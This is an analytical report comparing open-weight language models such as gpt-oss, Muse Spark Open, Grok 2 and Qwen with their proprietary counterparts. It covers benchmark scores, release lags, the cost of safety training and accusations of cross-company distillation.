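Soon after gpt-oss came out, many users complained that OpenAI had built it to pass tests. The users thezvi quotes called it "benchmaxxed", good at science and mathematics but poor at everything else, including using tools. Several guessed that OpenAI had pre-trained it mainly on text written by other models. One user, phil111, wrote that even OpenAI's smallest proprietary models had far more general knowledge. He accused the company of removing popular knowledge from the training data to protect ChatGPT from competition.

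The programmer Taelin found that gpt-oss-120b felt closer to o3 than to other open models, and clearly better than Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 on his own tests. But another user, Riccardo Spagni, called it "atrociously bad" compared with Kimi and Qwen models.

Some of the disagreement may come from faulty setups, because an open model's performance depends on how the hosting company runs it. Håvard Ihle ran both gpt-oss models on his WeirdML benchmark through different hosts. Gpt-oss-120b scored 35.5% through one set of hosts and 40.2% through another, while gpt-oss-20b scored 30.0% and 35.9%. The smaller model on the better host did slightly better than the larger one on the worse hosts.

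Artificial Analysis ran independent tests the day after the release. On its Intelligence Index at the time, gpt-oss-120b scored 58 and gpt-oss-20b scored 48. The larger model ranked above o3-mini and below o4-mini and o3, the same order as in most of OpenAI's comparisons. It was one point behind DeepSeek R1, whose file is ten times as large. Gpt-oss-120b used a quarter as many output tokens as o4-mini on these tests, so some of o4-mini's lead may have come from longer reasoning. Each gpt-oss-120b token cost about a sixth as much, so its total output cost roughly 1/25 as much as o4-mini's.

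The firm found "no particular areas of weakness", which seems to contradict the critics. But its index then included knowledge benchmarks that it later replaced with harder business tests, as *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports. A model trained heavily for academic questions could have scored evenly on the earlier index and still been weak at office work.

Vals AI's *GPT OSS 120B* covers more professions. These are the model's ranks on the tests with the most entrants:

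| Test | Rank | Position from the top |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 13 of 88 | 15% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21 of 98 | 21% |
| GPQA (science) | 31 of 91 | 34% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 38 of 94 | 40% |
| TaxEval (tax) | 41 of 96 | 43% |
| CorpFin (company finance) | 44 of 88 | 50% |
| LegalBench (law) | 65 of 110 | 59% |
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 55 of 89 | 62% |

The model did best in mathematics and programming and only moderately well in law and finance, which supports a mild version of the complaint. It ranked lower on some shorter lists, coming 35th of 37 on case law and 30th of 36 on a test for finance agents, but those lists probably contain mostly newer models. The ranks don't prove that OpenAI tuned the model for benchmarks, because a small model trained mainly for reasoning would show the same pattern, and o4-mini might too.

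The AIME scores show little sign that gpt-oss-120b had memorised the questions. Its pre-training data ends in June 2024, after the 2024 competition and before the 2025 one. Without tools, it scored 95.8% on the 2024 questions and 92.5% on the 2025 questions, a difference of one question. The 2025 questions could still have been in its post-training data.

The critics were right that the gpt-oss models were weak on factual knowledge, and OpenAI's own results support this. But they exaggerated the weakness and offered no evidence that OpenAI had deliberately removed knowledge to protect its sales. Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that gpt-oss-120b was slightly behind o4-mini overall, and furthest behind on work that depends on facts.

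### Sixteen months without a successor

When gpt-oss-120b was released, it was 6.5 points behind o3 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 came out two days later and widened the gap to 9.2 points.

OpenAI has since released other open-weight models, but for narrow purposes rather than general use. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss that check text against a safety policy. The company has also published a research model with 0.4 billion parameters and, in 2026, *privacy-filter*, which labels tokens in a text.

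In April 2026, OpenAI still listed gpt-oss on Hugging Face as its new open-weight language models. OpenAI's list of launches between July and early November included GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but no open-weight language model. The company used gpt-oss-120b to test its own chip in August, according to *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. There has been no sign of a successor since.

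Artificial Analysis has changed its index several times, so gpt-oss-120b's original score of 58 can't be compared with current scores. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol vs gpt-oss-120b* uses the same version of the index for both models, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, scores 47 while gpt-oss-120b scores 12. In its comparison of gpt-oss-120b with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the open model again scores 12 and Astra scores 53, so the gap grew from 35 points to 41 in two months.

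The size of the gap still depends on the test version. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model 57 points, and the firm now gives gpt-oss-120b 4, apparently because it has changed its tests again. That would make the gap 53 points, although neither model has changed. OpenAI has replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap between gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's current flagship is probably larger.

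If o4-mini and o3, released on 16 April 2025, were the first OpenAI models to reach gpt-oss-120b's level of general ability, then gpt-oss-120b was 111 days behind when it was released on 5 August 2025. By 5 December 2026 the lag had grown to 598 days. A lag that long isn't typical of open models, since Mozilla estimates that the best of them are about four months behind proprietary ones.

A comparison with the flagship might seem unfair to a model that runs on one chip. But gpt-oss-120b is also well behind a proprietary model that costs about the same per token, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)* shows:

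| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 38 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 39% | 20% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 54% | 34% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 84% | 52% |
| CritPt (research physics) | 21% | 1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 12% | 0% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 50% | 0% |

Gpt-oss-120b gets at least half of Luna's score on the exam questions, scientific programming and long documents. It completes none of the business workflows, while GPT-6 Astra completes 69%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to use tools, and in 2025 it did well on short customer-service tasks, but newer tests require agents to do much longer and more complicated work. The score of zero also doesn't show whether gpt-oss-120b came close to completing any of the workflows.

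Calculating a transfer ratio requires two generations of open models, and OpenAI has released only one in this family. For the period after that release, the open family's gain is zero, so the ratio is zero whenever the proprietary models improve. The release did give the public much of what OpenAI's small reasoning models could do in spring 2025.

OpenAI has continued to pass gains from its flagship to smaller models that it sells. It released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, and says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained them with "similar methods" to bring Astra's advances to cheaper models. It had described the link between gpt-oss and o3 in almost the same terms. A newer open model could presumably benefit in the same way if OpenAI trained and released one.

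## What changed when Meta released the weights of Muse Spark?

Muse Spark Open is nearly as capable as Muse Spark 1.2, its proprietary source, scoring about one point lower on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It scores roughly five points below Muse Spark 1.3, which has the same base model, and probably more than ten points below Muse Wonder, a larger proprietary model that Meta launched three days before releasing the weights.

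### From Llama to Muse Spark Open

Until 2026 Meta published the weights of its language models, most recently Llama 4 in April 2025. It then reorganised its AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and released nothing new for a year. The first Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026 and was Meta's first model without open weights, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Fortune (2026) called it more proprietary than rivals' paid models because Meta let only selected partners connect their own software to it. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

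Meta then upgraded Muse Spark three times, to 1.1 on 9 July, 1.2 on 5 August and 1.3 on 2 September. It also released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. On 12 October it launched two proprietary models, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, and on 15 October it published Muse Spark Open. By 9 November it was also selling a cheap proprietary model called Muse Ember.

Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index several times over these months, so the scores below can be compared only within a column. "xhigh" and "max" are settings for how much the model reasons.

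| Model | April | 5 August | 2 September | Mid-October | After 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 52 | 43 | – | – | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | – | 51 | 53 | – | – |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | – | 54 | 57 | – | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (xhigh) | – | – | 61 | – | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | – | – | 62 | – | 37 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | – | – | – | – | 44 |
| Muse Wonder Full | – | – | – | 56 | – |
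| Muse Spark Open | – | – | – | Above 38 | About 33 or less |
| Muse Ember (max) | – | – | – | – | 36 |

The two entries for Muse Spark Open are limits inferred from other models' scores. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) gives Mistral Large 4 a score of 38 and calls Muse Spark Open smarter. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced its new index on 27 October, it ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 highest among models whose weights were already public. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the DeepSeek model a score of 33, so Muse Spark Open probably scored no higher.

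The release greatly improved the choice of American open models. That day, Artificial Analysis still listed Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the leader, with a score of 26. Muse Spark Open beat it by more than 12 points but remained behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which had come out in the summer. This was to be expected, since Kimi K3 had already outscored Muse Spark 1.2 when Meta began selling it.

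### Why this is the cleanest comparison

Gemma and gpt-oss differ from their proprietary relatives in several ways, some of them undisclosed. Meta has described only one change between Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Spark Open, which is extra safety training, so any difference in their scores should come from that training. Muse Spark 1.3's lead should come from later training and longer reasoning, since it has the same base. Only Muse Wonder has a different, larger base.

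The release also made it possible to estimate the sizes of 1.2 and 1.3, which Meta still sells and whose parameter counts it hadn't published. Extra safety training doesn't normally add parameters, so 1.2 presumably has 816 billion too, and 1.3 probably has the same number because it was built on the same base.

The models' inputs are weak independent evidence that the open version descends from 1.2. Muse Spark Open can process audio, according to the PyTorch team. Artificial Analysis lists speech as an input for 1.2 but only text, images and video for 1.3, so the open model can do something that Meta doesn't offer with the newer version.

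| Compared with Muse Spark Open | Main difference | Lead over Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | No extra safety training | About 1 point |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Later training; longer reasoning | About 5 or 6 points |
| Muse Wonder | Larger base; newer training | At least about 11 points |
| Muse Wonder Full | Larger base; newer training | At most 17 points |

The figure for 1.3 is the sum of Lambert's one point and the four- or five-point lead that 1.3 had over 1.2 in September. The sum is approximate because the index changed between those two measurements. On the index in use since 27 October, 1.3 scores 37 and Muse Spark Open about 33 or less, a gap of about four points or more, which is roughly consistent with the sum. The figures for the two Wonder models also come from different versions of the index.

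### What the extra safety training cost

Muse Spark Open scored lower than Muse Spark 1.3, which had come out six weeks earlier, and this led many observers to suspect that the safety training had "broken" it. Lambert thought Meta had started from Muse Spark 1.2 instead, which would make the drop only one point. He noted that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had said in August that the company was preparing to open 1.2. The PyTorch team also names 1.2 in its announcement, so Lambert was almost certainly right.

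His one point is the difference between two index scores that Artificial Analysis publishes as whole numbers, so the actual difference could be anything from just above zero to just below two. The developer site Tenten gives the scores of versions 1.1 and 1.2 to one decimal place, 53.2 and 56.8, a gain of 3.6 points. The safety training therefore lowered the score by at most a little over half of what the previous upgrade had added.

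Differences in hosting or ordinary variation between runs could also have moved the score by a point. Meta runs 1.2 on its own servers, while outside companies such as Baseten, Groq and Together AI host Muse Spark Open. When Håvard Ihle tested gpt-oss-120b through different hosts, its score varied by almost five points. A poor host could make the safety training appear to lower the score more than it did, and variation between runs could hide some of the loss.

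An average can also hide a larger drop on some tests. The index covers office work, programming, science and factual knowledge, but has no separate test of hacking or dangerous biology, the areas where safety training is most likely to limit a model's answers. One point is therefore a fair estimate of the loss on everyday work, but weak evidence about the loss in those areas.

Anyone with enough hardware could check the estimate by running both models in the same software for as long as Meta keeps 1.2 available, though Meta could do it more easily. At release, Meta published a model card and a description of its test methods, and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Its safety report on the first, closed Muse Spark ran to more than 150 pages. Scores for the same model before and after the training would be the most useful addition to the new report for measuring how much the training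 lowered performance.

### What the next version added

For Muse Spark 1.3, Meta drew on months of widespread use of its coding agent and its paid interface, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Meta published scores for both versions:

| Test | Muse Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens (finding details in very long inputs) | 55.5 | 98.1 | 42.6 |
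| MRCR, 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 66.3 | 98.5 | 32.2 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long programming tasks) | 55.0 | 75.4 | 20.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit (operating a computer) | 47.6 | 66.9 | 19.3 |
| SWEAtlas (understanding a codebase) | 46.2 | 59.4 | 13.2 |
| Agentic IF Index (following instructions; Meta's own test) | 46.2 | 57.8 | 11.6 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 38.2 | 49.6 | 11.4 |
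| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 82.9 | 88.8 | 5.9 |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 85.9 | 90.3 | 4.4 |
| JobBench (professional tool use) | 61.6 | 64.9 | 3.3 |

Several of these gains are large for two models with the same base, so an open model can miss a lot even when its base is current. But Meta ran the newer model at a higher reasoning setting, so the table overstates what the training alone achieved. Artificial Analysis tested 1.3 at both settings:

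| Test | 1.2 (xhigh) | 1.3 (xhigh) | 1.3 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work, Elo rating) | 1615 | 1709 | 1754 |
| Tau3-Bench Banking (customer service with tools) | 35% | 47% | 52% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| CritPt (research physics) | 18% | 26% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 45% | 47% | 49% |
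| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 83% | 79% | 79% |
| AA-Omniscience (factual questions answered correctly) | 45% | 42% | 44% |

On office work, about two thirds of the points (94 of 139) appeared without any change of setting. The share was similar for the banking tasks, at 12 of 17 points. But even at the same setting, 1.3 took in about 57% more tokens per task in the agent tests, while its output grew by only 8%. The newer model may simply take more steps before it stops. Users of Muse Spark Open could reproduce some of that by prompting it to continue, though they would pay for the extra computation.

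The results for long inputs conflict. By Meta's figures, 1.3 finds details in very long inputs almost perfectly, but Artificial Analysis found it slightly worse than 1.2 at reasoning over long documents. Finding a passage is a different skill from drawing conclusions from several passages, and Meta may have improved one without the other. For analysing long reports, 1.3 may therefore be no better than the open model.

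Factual knowledge didn't improve either. Artificial Analysis attributes the small drop in correct answers to the model declining more often when unsure. Its *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports the same pattern one version earlier, when 1.2 answered fewer factual questions correctly than 1.1 (38% against 41%) but its hallucination rate fell from 38% to 28%. Models acquire most of their facts in pre-training, so Muse Spark Open should know about as much as 1.3. The later version may be better at recognising what it doesn't know.

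The software used to run the model also affects some of these scores. Tenten points out that Meta got its 82.9 for Muse Spark 1.2 on Terminal-Bench by running the model inside Muse Code, the company's own coding agent. Meta had tested 1.1 in a different program, mini-swe-agent, and got 76.2. Meta's two scores are 6.7 points apart, but Artificial Analysis measured a gain of only 2 points, from 78% to 80%. Meta had also trained 1.2 on successful runs in Muse Code and tuned it for that program's tools. Muse Spark Open probably inherited this training, so it may do less well with other software.

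### How far ahead the flagship is

Before 12 October, Muse Spark 1.3 was Meta's best available model, and an open-weight Muse Spark 1.2 would have been about five points behind it. The launch of Muse Wonder, three days before the weights came out, at least doubled that gap. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported a score of 56 for Muse Wonder Full, which only Claude Opus 5.5 beat.

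If Meta had released the weights of 1.3 instead, the open model would have trailed Muse Wonder by a sizeable 7 points on the current index. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes part of the improvement to "larger, stronger base models". Meta compared 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort, on tasks it had targeted in post-training and on tasks it had not. Both models did better on the untargeted tasks when they reasoned for longer. But at a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full scored higher on the untargeted ones than the trend for 1.3 predicted.

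Meta concludes that skills learned in post-training carry over more widely when the base model is stronger. If so, the gap between Muse Spark Open and the flagship would be wider on unusual tasks than on popular benchmarks. Meta's evidence for its conclusion is one comparison of two models, and it doesn't show that the base was the only relevant difference between them. The larger model, Muse Wonder, also costs more to run, at $6.95 per index task against $2.39 for 1.3, both at their highest settings.

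The lag is easier to determine than the gap. Muse Spark 1.1 scored three or four points below Muse Spark 1.2, while the open model is only about one point below 1.2. Muse Spark 1.2 was therefore the first proprietary Muse model to reach the open model's level. The lag was 71 days when the open model was released and had grown to 122 days by 5 December. Meta has released the weights of only one full-sized Muse model, so there is no transfer ratio yet.

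### The small-model route

Meta released Muse Glimmer much sooner, five days after it began selling Muse Spark 1.2. Meta presents it as a model for local agents that manage a person's schedule, draft replies and organise files. This work requires access to a lot of private information, and Muse Glimmer is small enough to do it on the person's own computer.

Muse Glimmer lost far more capability than the full-sized open model, which lost about one point on the index. In its risk assessment, Meta called Muse Glimmer broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark, which scored 43 on the index when 1.2 scored 54. If that judgement holds for the tests in the index, Muse Glimmer was at least 11 points behind 1.2.

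Muse Ember suggests that Meta's cheaper models are improving quickly. In November it scored 36, one point below Muse Spark 1.3 and probably above Muse Spark Open, which Meta had released less than a month earlier. It matched Muse Wonder on business workflows, at 68.1%, and cost about a fiftieth as much per index task. It was much weaker on factual questions, answering 21.1% correctly and declining to answer 64%. Meta hasn't disclosed Muse Ember's size or whether it learned from a bigger model, and the weights aren't public. An open model like it would be more useful to most people than one with 816 billion parameters.

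Outsiders can now try to make such a model themselves. Muse Spark Open can serve as the teacher, since anyone who runs it can see its token probabilities. Outsiders can also train it further, and Meta has added support for this to its TorchTitan software. Muse Spark 1.3 shows that the same base can become more capable, but outsiders don't have the data and training tasks Meta used.

The licence makes distillation legally uncertain. Lambert reads its conditions as covering the model's outputs and anything derived from it, as well as the weights, so a developer who trained a student model on text from Muse Spark Open might have to meet them. The conditions include displaying "Built with Muse" on products, following Meta's acceptable-use policy and, for companies with revenue above $20 million a month, getting a separate licence. No court has tested these terms, and Lambert expects many people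 to ignore them and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

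## What do other companies' model families show?

Meta released a slightly altered Muse Spark 1.2 after 71 days. Elon Musk's xAI has also published whole flagships, but only once they were out of date. Alibaba publishes some Qwen models but keeps its best ones proprietary. The French company Mistral now publishes its flagship. But some of the strongest open models come from companies with no better proprietary model to draw on.

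### Grok: the flagship, a year late

xAI published its first weights on 17 March 2024. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, under a licence that allows almost any use. It was the raw base model from the end of pre-training in October 2023, with no fine-tuning for conversation. Anyone who downloaded it got the network behind xAI's chatbot without the training that had made it a chatbot.

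The second release was more complete. In August 2025 Musk announced that xAI had opened "Grok 2.5", which he called its best model of the previous year. The download page, xAI's *Grok 2*, uses the older name and describes a post-trained model of about 500 gigabytes that needs eight graphics chips. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, the licence forbids using the model to develop or train other large AI models.

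| Model | First offered | Weights released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 (base model only) | November 2023 | March 2024 | About 4 months |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | About 12 months |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026 | Still unreleased in July 2026 |

Epoch AI dates the Grok 2 it tested to December 2024, so the delay for Grok 2 is closer to eight months if xAI published an updated version.

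Publishing a proprietary model's weights avoids the losses of distillation, but competing models improve before the release. When Grok 2 was new, xAI reported that it scored 56.0% on the science test GPQA, against 51.1% for Meta's Llama 3 405B, then one of the best open models. By the time xAI released the weights, the public already had a better open model. Epoch AI's *Grok 3* lists GPQA Diamond scores of 54% for Grok 2 and 66% for an open Qwen model from April 2025. On Epoch AI's general index, Grok 2 has 130 points, the Qwen model has 137 and Grok 3 has 138.

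Musk promised in the same announcement to open-source Grok 3 "in about 6 months", according to The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5, promises Grok 3* (2025). When the six months were up, he answered "Yes" to a question on X about the promise, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open sourcing Grok 3* reported that the weights were still unreleased in July 2026, and there has been no sign of them since. Epoch AI still labels Grok 3 as closed, but this is weak evidence because it labels Grok 2 the same way.

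Meanwhile, the company has renamed itself SpaceXAI and launched two new flagship models a month apart in the summer of 2026, the second being Grok 4.6 (SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026)). If it released Grok 3's weights now, the model would be almost 22 months old and would score below an open Qwen model from July 2025.

### Qwen: a closed top tier that open models keep overtaking

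Alibaba's best Qwen models, whose names end in "Max", have been proprietary since late 2025, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes. Alibaba also sells access to models called Plus and Flash, and at least some of these seem to be its open models under another name. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* lists Plus as closed, but the size in brackets matches that of an open model Alibaba released the same week.

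| Proprietary Qwen | Open Qwen | Test | Proprietary score | Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | Qwen3, July 2025 | Epoch AI's index | 142 | 143 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, January 2026 | Qwen3 235B 2507, July 2025 | Artificial Analysis' index | 40 | 29 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, February 2026 | Qwen3.5, February 2026 | Epoch AI's index | 147 | 148 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, February 2026 | Qwen3.5, February 2026 | Epoch AI's index | 144 | 144 |

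The scores for Plus and Flash are as expected if each pair shares its weights. More surprisingly, Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Max* (first row) puts Alibaba's new flagship a point below an open model two months older. This is probably because the version with extended reasoning came later.

That version did much better. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Qwen3-Max-Thinking 40 points, 11 more than the best open Qwen in the comparison. The lead lasted about three weeks. On 17 February, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026) gave the new open model 45. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 47 in both comparisons, so a change in the index is unlikely to explain the higher score. Alibaba may have used the Max model to train the open one, but imitation alone would probably not have put the open model five points ahead. More likely, Alibaba used the same research for both models and applied the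 newer results to the open one first.

Smaller open Qwen models improved just as quickly. The 35-billion-parameter model outperforms a 235-billion-parameter predecessor, and The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* attributes the gain to better data, architecture and reinforcement learning. The newer model leads by only one point on Epoch AI's index, 144 to 143, but it needs about a seventh of the memory.

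Alibaba began the next generation with the proprietary model. It launched Qwen3.7-Max on 20 May 2026 and had not published any Qwen3.7 weights five days later, according to Digital Applied (2026). Qwen3.8 Max then scored 56 on the index, up from 46 for its predecessor on the same version (The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*).

The same generation includes Qwen 3.8 27B, the successor to an open model of the same size. It scored 52, according to Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The index may have changed between the two reports, since GLM-5.2 has 51 points in one and 53 in the other. Relative to GLM-5.2 in the same report, the Max model scored five points higher and the 27B model one point lower, so the gap between the two Qwen models is about six points. That is a small gap for a model that can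 run on a single GPU, but it would probably be much wider on a test of obscure facts.

Alibaba's Max customers are paying partly for a model that works longer on each task. On a test of office work, Max took 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for its predecessor, and its rating was 468 Elo points higher. Users of an open model could get some of that gain by letting it work longer, though Max used fifteen times as many input tokens as its predecessor.

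### Mistral: the open version is the better one

Mistral used to publish the weights of many small models and sell some larger ones, such as Mistral Medium 3 in 2025, only as a service. Much of that division has disappeared. Mistral's *Model weights* lists downloads for two versions of Mistral Large from 2024, and the company has since published the weights of Mistral Large 3 and the 128-billion-parameter Medium 3.5 (AI Productivity's *Mistral Releases 128-Billion Parameter Open-Weight Model on Hugging Face*).

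Mistral Large 4 was proprietary for 23 days. Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors and opened a paid preview on 6 October 2026. The company planned to release the weights on 27 October, after developers, security specialists and governments had tried the model (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). It released them two days late, on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

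Mistral used those weeks for more reinforcement learning. It reports that the preview scored 28% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, while the released model scored 41% with 30% fewer output tokens. Mistral tested the preview itself but took the released model's score from Artificial Analysis, so some of the 13-point difference may come from how the tests were run. Both Mistral and Meta improved a finished base with further training, but Mistral made the improved version available for download, while Meta kept Muse Spark 1.3 for its customers.

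Mistral has a commercial reason to do this. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is pitching Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to proprietary AI. That pitch would be weaker if the download were worse than the service.

### Open models with no stronger relative

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their leading models, and none of them is known to have a stronger proprietary model. Comparing their models with open models that do have a proprietary relative therefore tests whether such a relative helps. If it gives a large advantage, Qwen, Gemma and Muse Spark Open should be clearly better than open models of similar size and date that have no such relative.

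Early 2026 is a good time to compare them, because several companies released large open models within weeks of each other. These are scores on Artificial Analysis' index from January and February:

| Open model | Stronger proprietary model at the same company? | Parameters, total and active | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | None known | 744 billion, 40 billion | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | None known | 1 trillion, 32 billion | 47 |
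| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (Alibaba) | Max line, though its January model scored only 40 | 397 billion, 17 billion | 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | None known | 671 billion, 37 billion | 42 |

Qwen3.5 is in the middle. It beat a DeepSeek model with twice as many active parameters, but it was also newer. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, one point above a Z.ai model released two days earlier. Neither index shows an advantage that only a company with a closed flagship could have had.

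Muse Spark Open is a stronger test because it is almost a copy of a proprietary model. Its nearest match in size is GLM-5.2, which came out four months earlier and has 753 billion parameters to Muse Spark Open's 816 billion. Lambert places Muse Spark Open somewhat above GLM-5.2, about level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM-5.3. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 18 August, two months before Muse Spark Open, and had no proprietary flagship to copy.

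Muse Spark Open scored only 6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Kimi K3 scored 21%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 31%, GLM-5.3 40% and Mistral's own model 41%. Mistral published this comparison, in which its model comes first. Meta had also trained Muse Spark for Meta's own coding agent, so the 6% may partly reflect unfamiliar software. The ratio between the scores is therefore not a reliable measure of how much better Mistral's model is at programming. Still, being closely related to a strong proprietary model did not guarantee a strong result on this benchmark.

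Among small models, one Gemma 4 model and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 both score 144 on Epoch AI's index (Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*). This tie is less informative because both companies also have stronger proprietary models, Gemini and Qwen Max. It shows only that Gemma benefited no more from Gemini than Qwen3.5 did from Qwen Max.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Taboga (2026), *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Muse Spark Open, so comparing the two isn't a fair comparison. Alibaba's later proprietary flagship, Qwen3.8 Max, scored a point lower than Kimi K3. In September, Mozilla found that proprietary models held the top four places on the index and open models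 held the next four.

### Learning from another company's model

These companies may still have distilled proprietary models from other firms. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, OpenAI told reporters it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but gave no details. OpenAI's terms of use forbid this. In a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions, including by using third-party services that hid where the requests came from.

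Later that month, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based the attribution on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it.

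The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters. DeepSeek had already answered the earlier charge in its R1 paper, as published in *Nature* in September 2025. The company denied deliberately training its base model on text from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained many answers generated by those models. The charge and the denial could both be partly true, since a company can collect some of a rival's output from the web without opening an account with that rival.

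Even if Anthropic's counts are right, they measure requests and are not a good guide to what the rivals gained. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train the small models it distilled from R1, while the 13 million attributed to MiniMax are 16 times that number. Anthropic's accusation also did not name Z.ai, whose GLM-5 was the best open model in February 2026. That doesn't prove Z.ai took nothing, but it makes it harder to explain the Chinese models' progress mainly by copying Claude. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, considers the effectiveness and cost of distillation unresolved.

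OpenAI evidently takes the risk of distillation seriously. In August 2026 it gave notice that it would cut off Grok Build, a rival's coding agent that runs on OpenAI's models among others. *오픈AI, 8월 통보한 그록 빌드 차단 철회* (송, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the plan in December after a deal with SpaceX that was conditional on stronger defences against distillation. The article also reports that the success rate of attempts to extract a model's reasoning fell from 54.0% to 0.2%. Reasoning is the obvious thing to protect, given how much DeepSeek's small student models gained from worked solutions.

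### How much credit the relative deserves

The open version of Grok 2 has the same capabilities as the proprietary model but was released a year later. Nearly the same is true of Muse Spark Open. In both cases, the company could have released a weaker model or none, and the capabilities the public got came from the proprietary work.

Gemma, gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen models are harder to judge because their developers trained them separately and disclosed little about any teacher model. Unrelated companies have reached similar levels at similar sizes, so that progress doesn't require a proprietary relative at the same company. These models may still have benefited from one, but scores alone can't show whether they did. Distillation between companies further complicates the comparison, since a supposedly unrelated model may have been trained partly on outputs from Claude or GPT.

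I would therefore credit a proprietary relative with most of an open model's gains only when the company has published the relative's weights or named it as the teacher. Otherwise, a good score for the proprietary model is weak evidence about the open one. A company could settle this for its own family by training the same open model twice, with and without help from the flagship. Google ran such a comparison for Gemma 2 with a small teacher, but no company has published one with a flagship as the teacher.

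## Do refusals and other behaviour carry over?

A model's capabilities are what it can do, while its behaviour is what it tends to do. Behaviour includes which requests it refuses, how easily a user can talk it out of refusing, whose instructions it follows, how honest it is and what tone it takes. Two models can be equally good at chemistry and still differ in which chemistry questions they answer. Companies instil most of a model's behaviour in post-training, so an open model that shares only a base model or a set of methods with a proprietary one may behave quite differently.

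OpenAI has published the most direct comparison. Its gpt-oss models refuse harmful requests about as reliably as o4-mini but are worse at handling conflicting instructions. Google compares Gemma 4's safety only with that of older Gemma models, and Meta announced Muse Spark Open without giving refusal rates.

### gpt-oss and o4-mini

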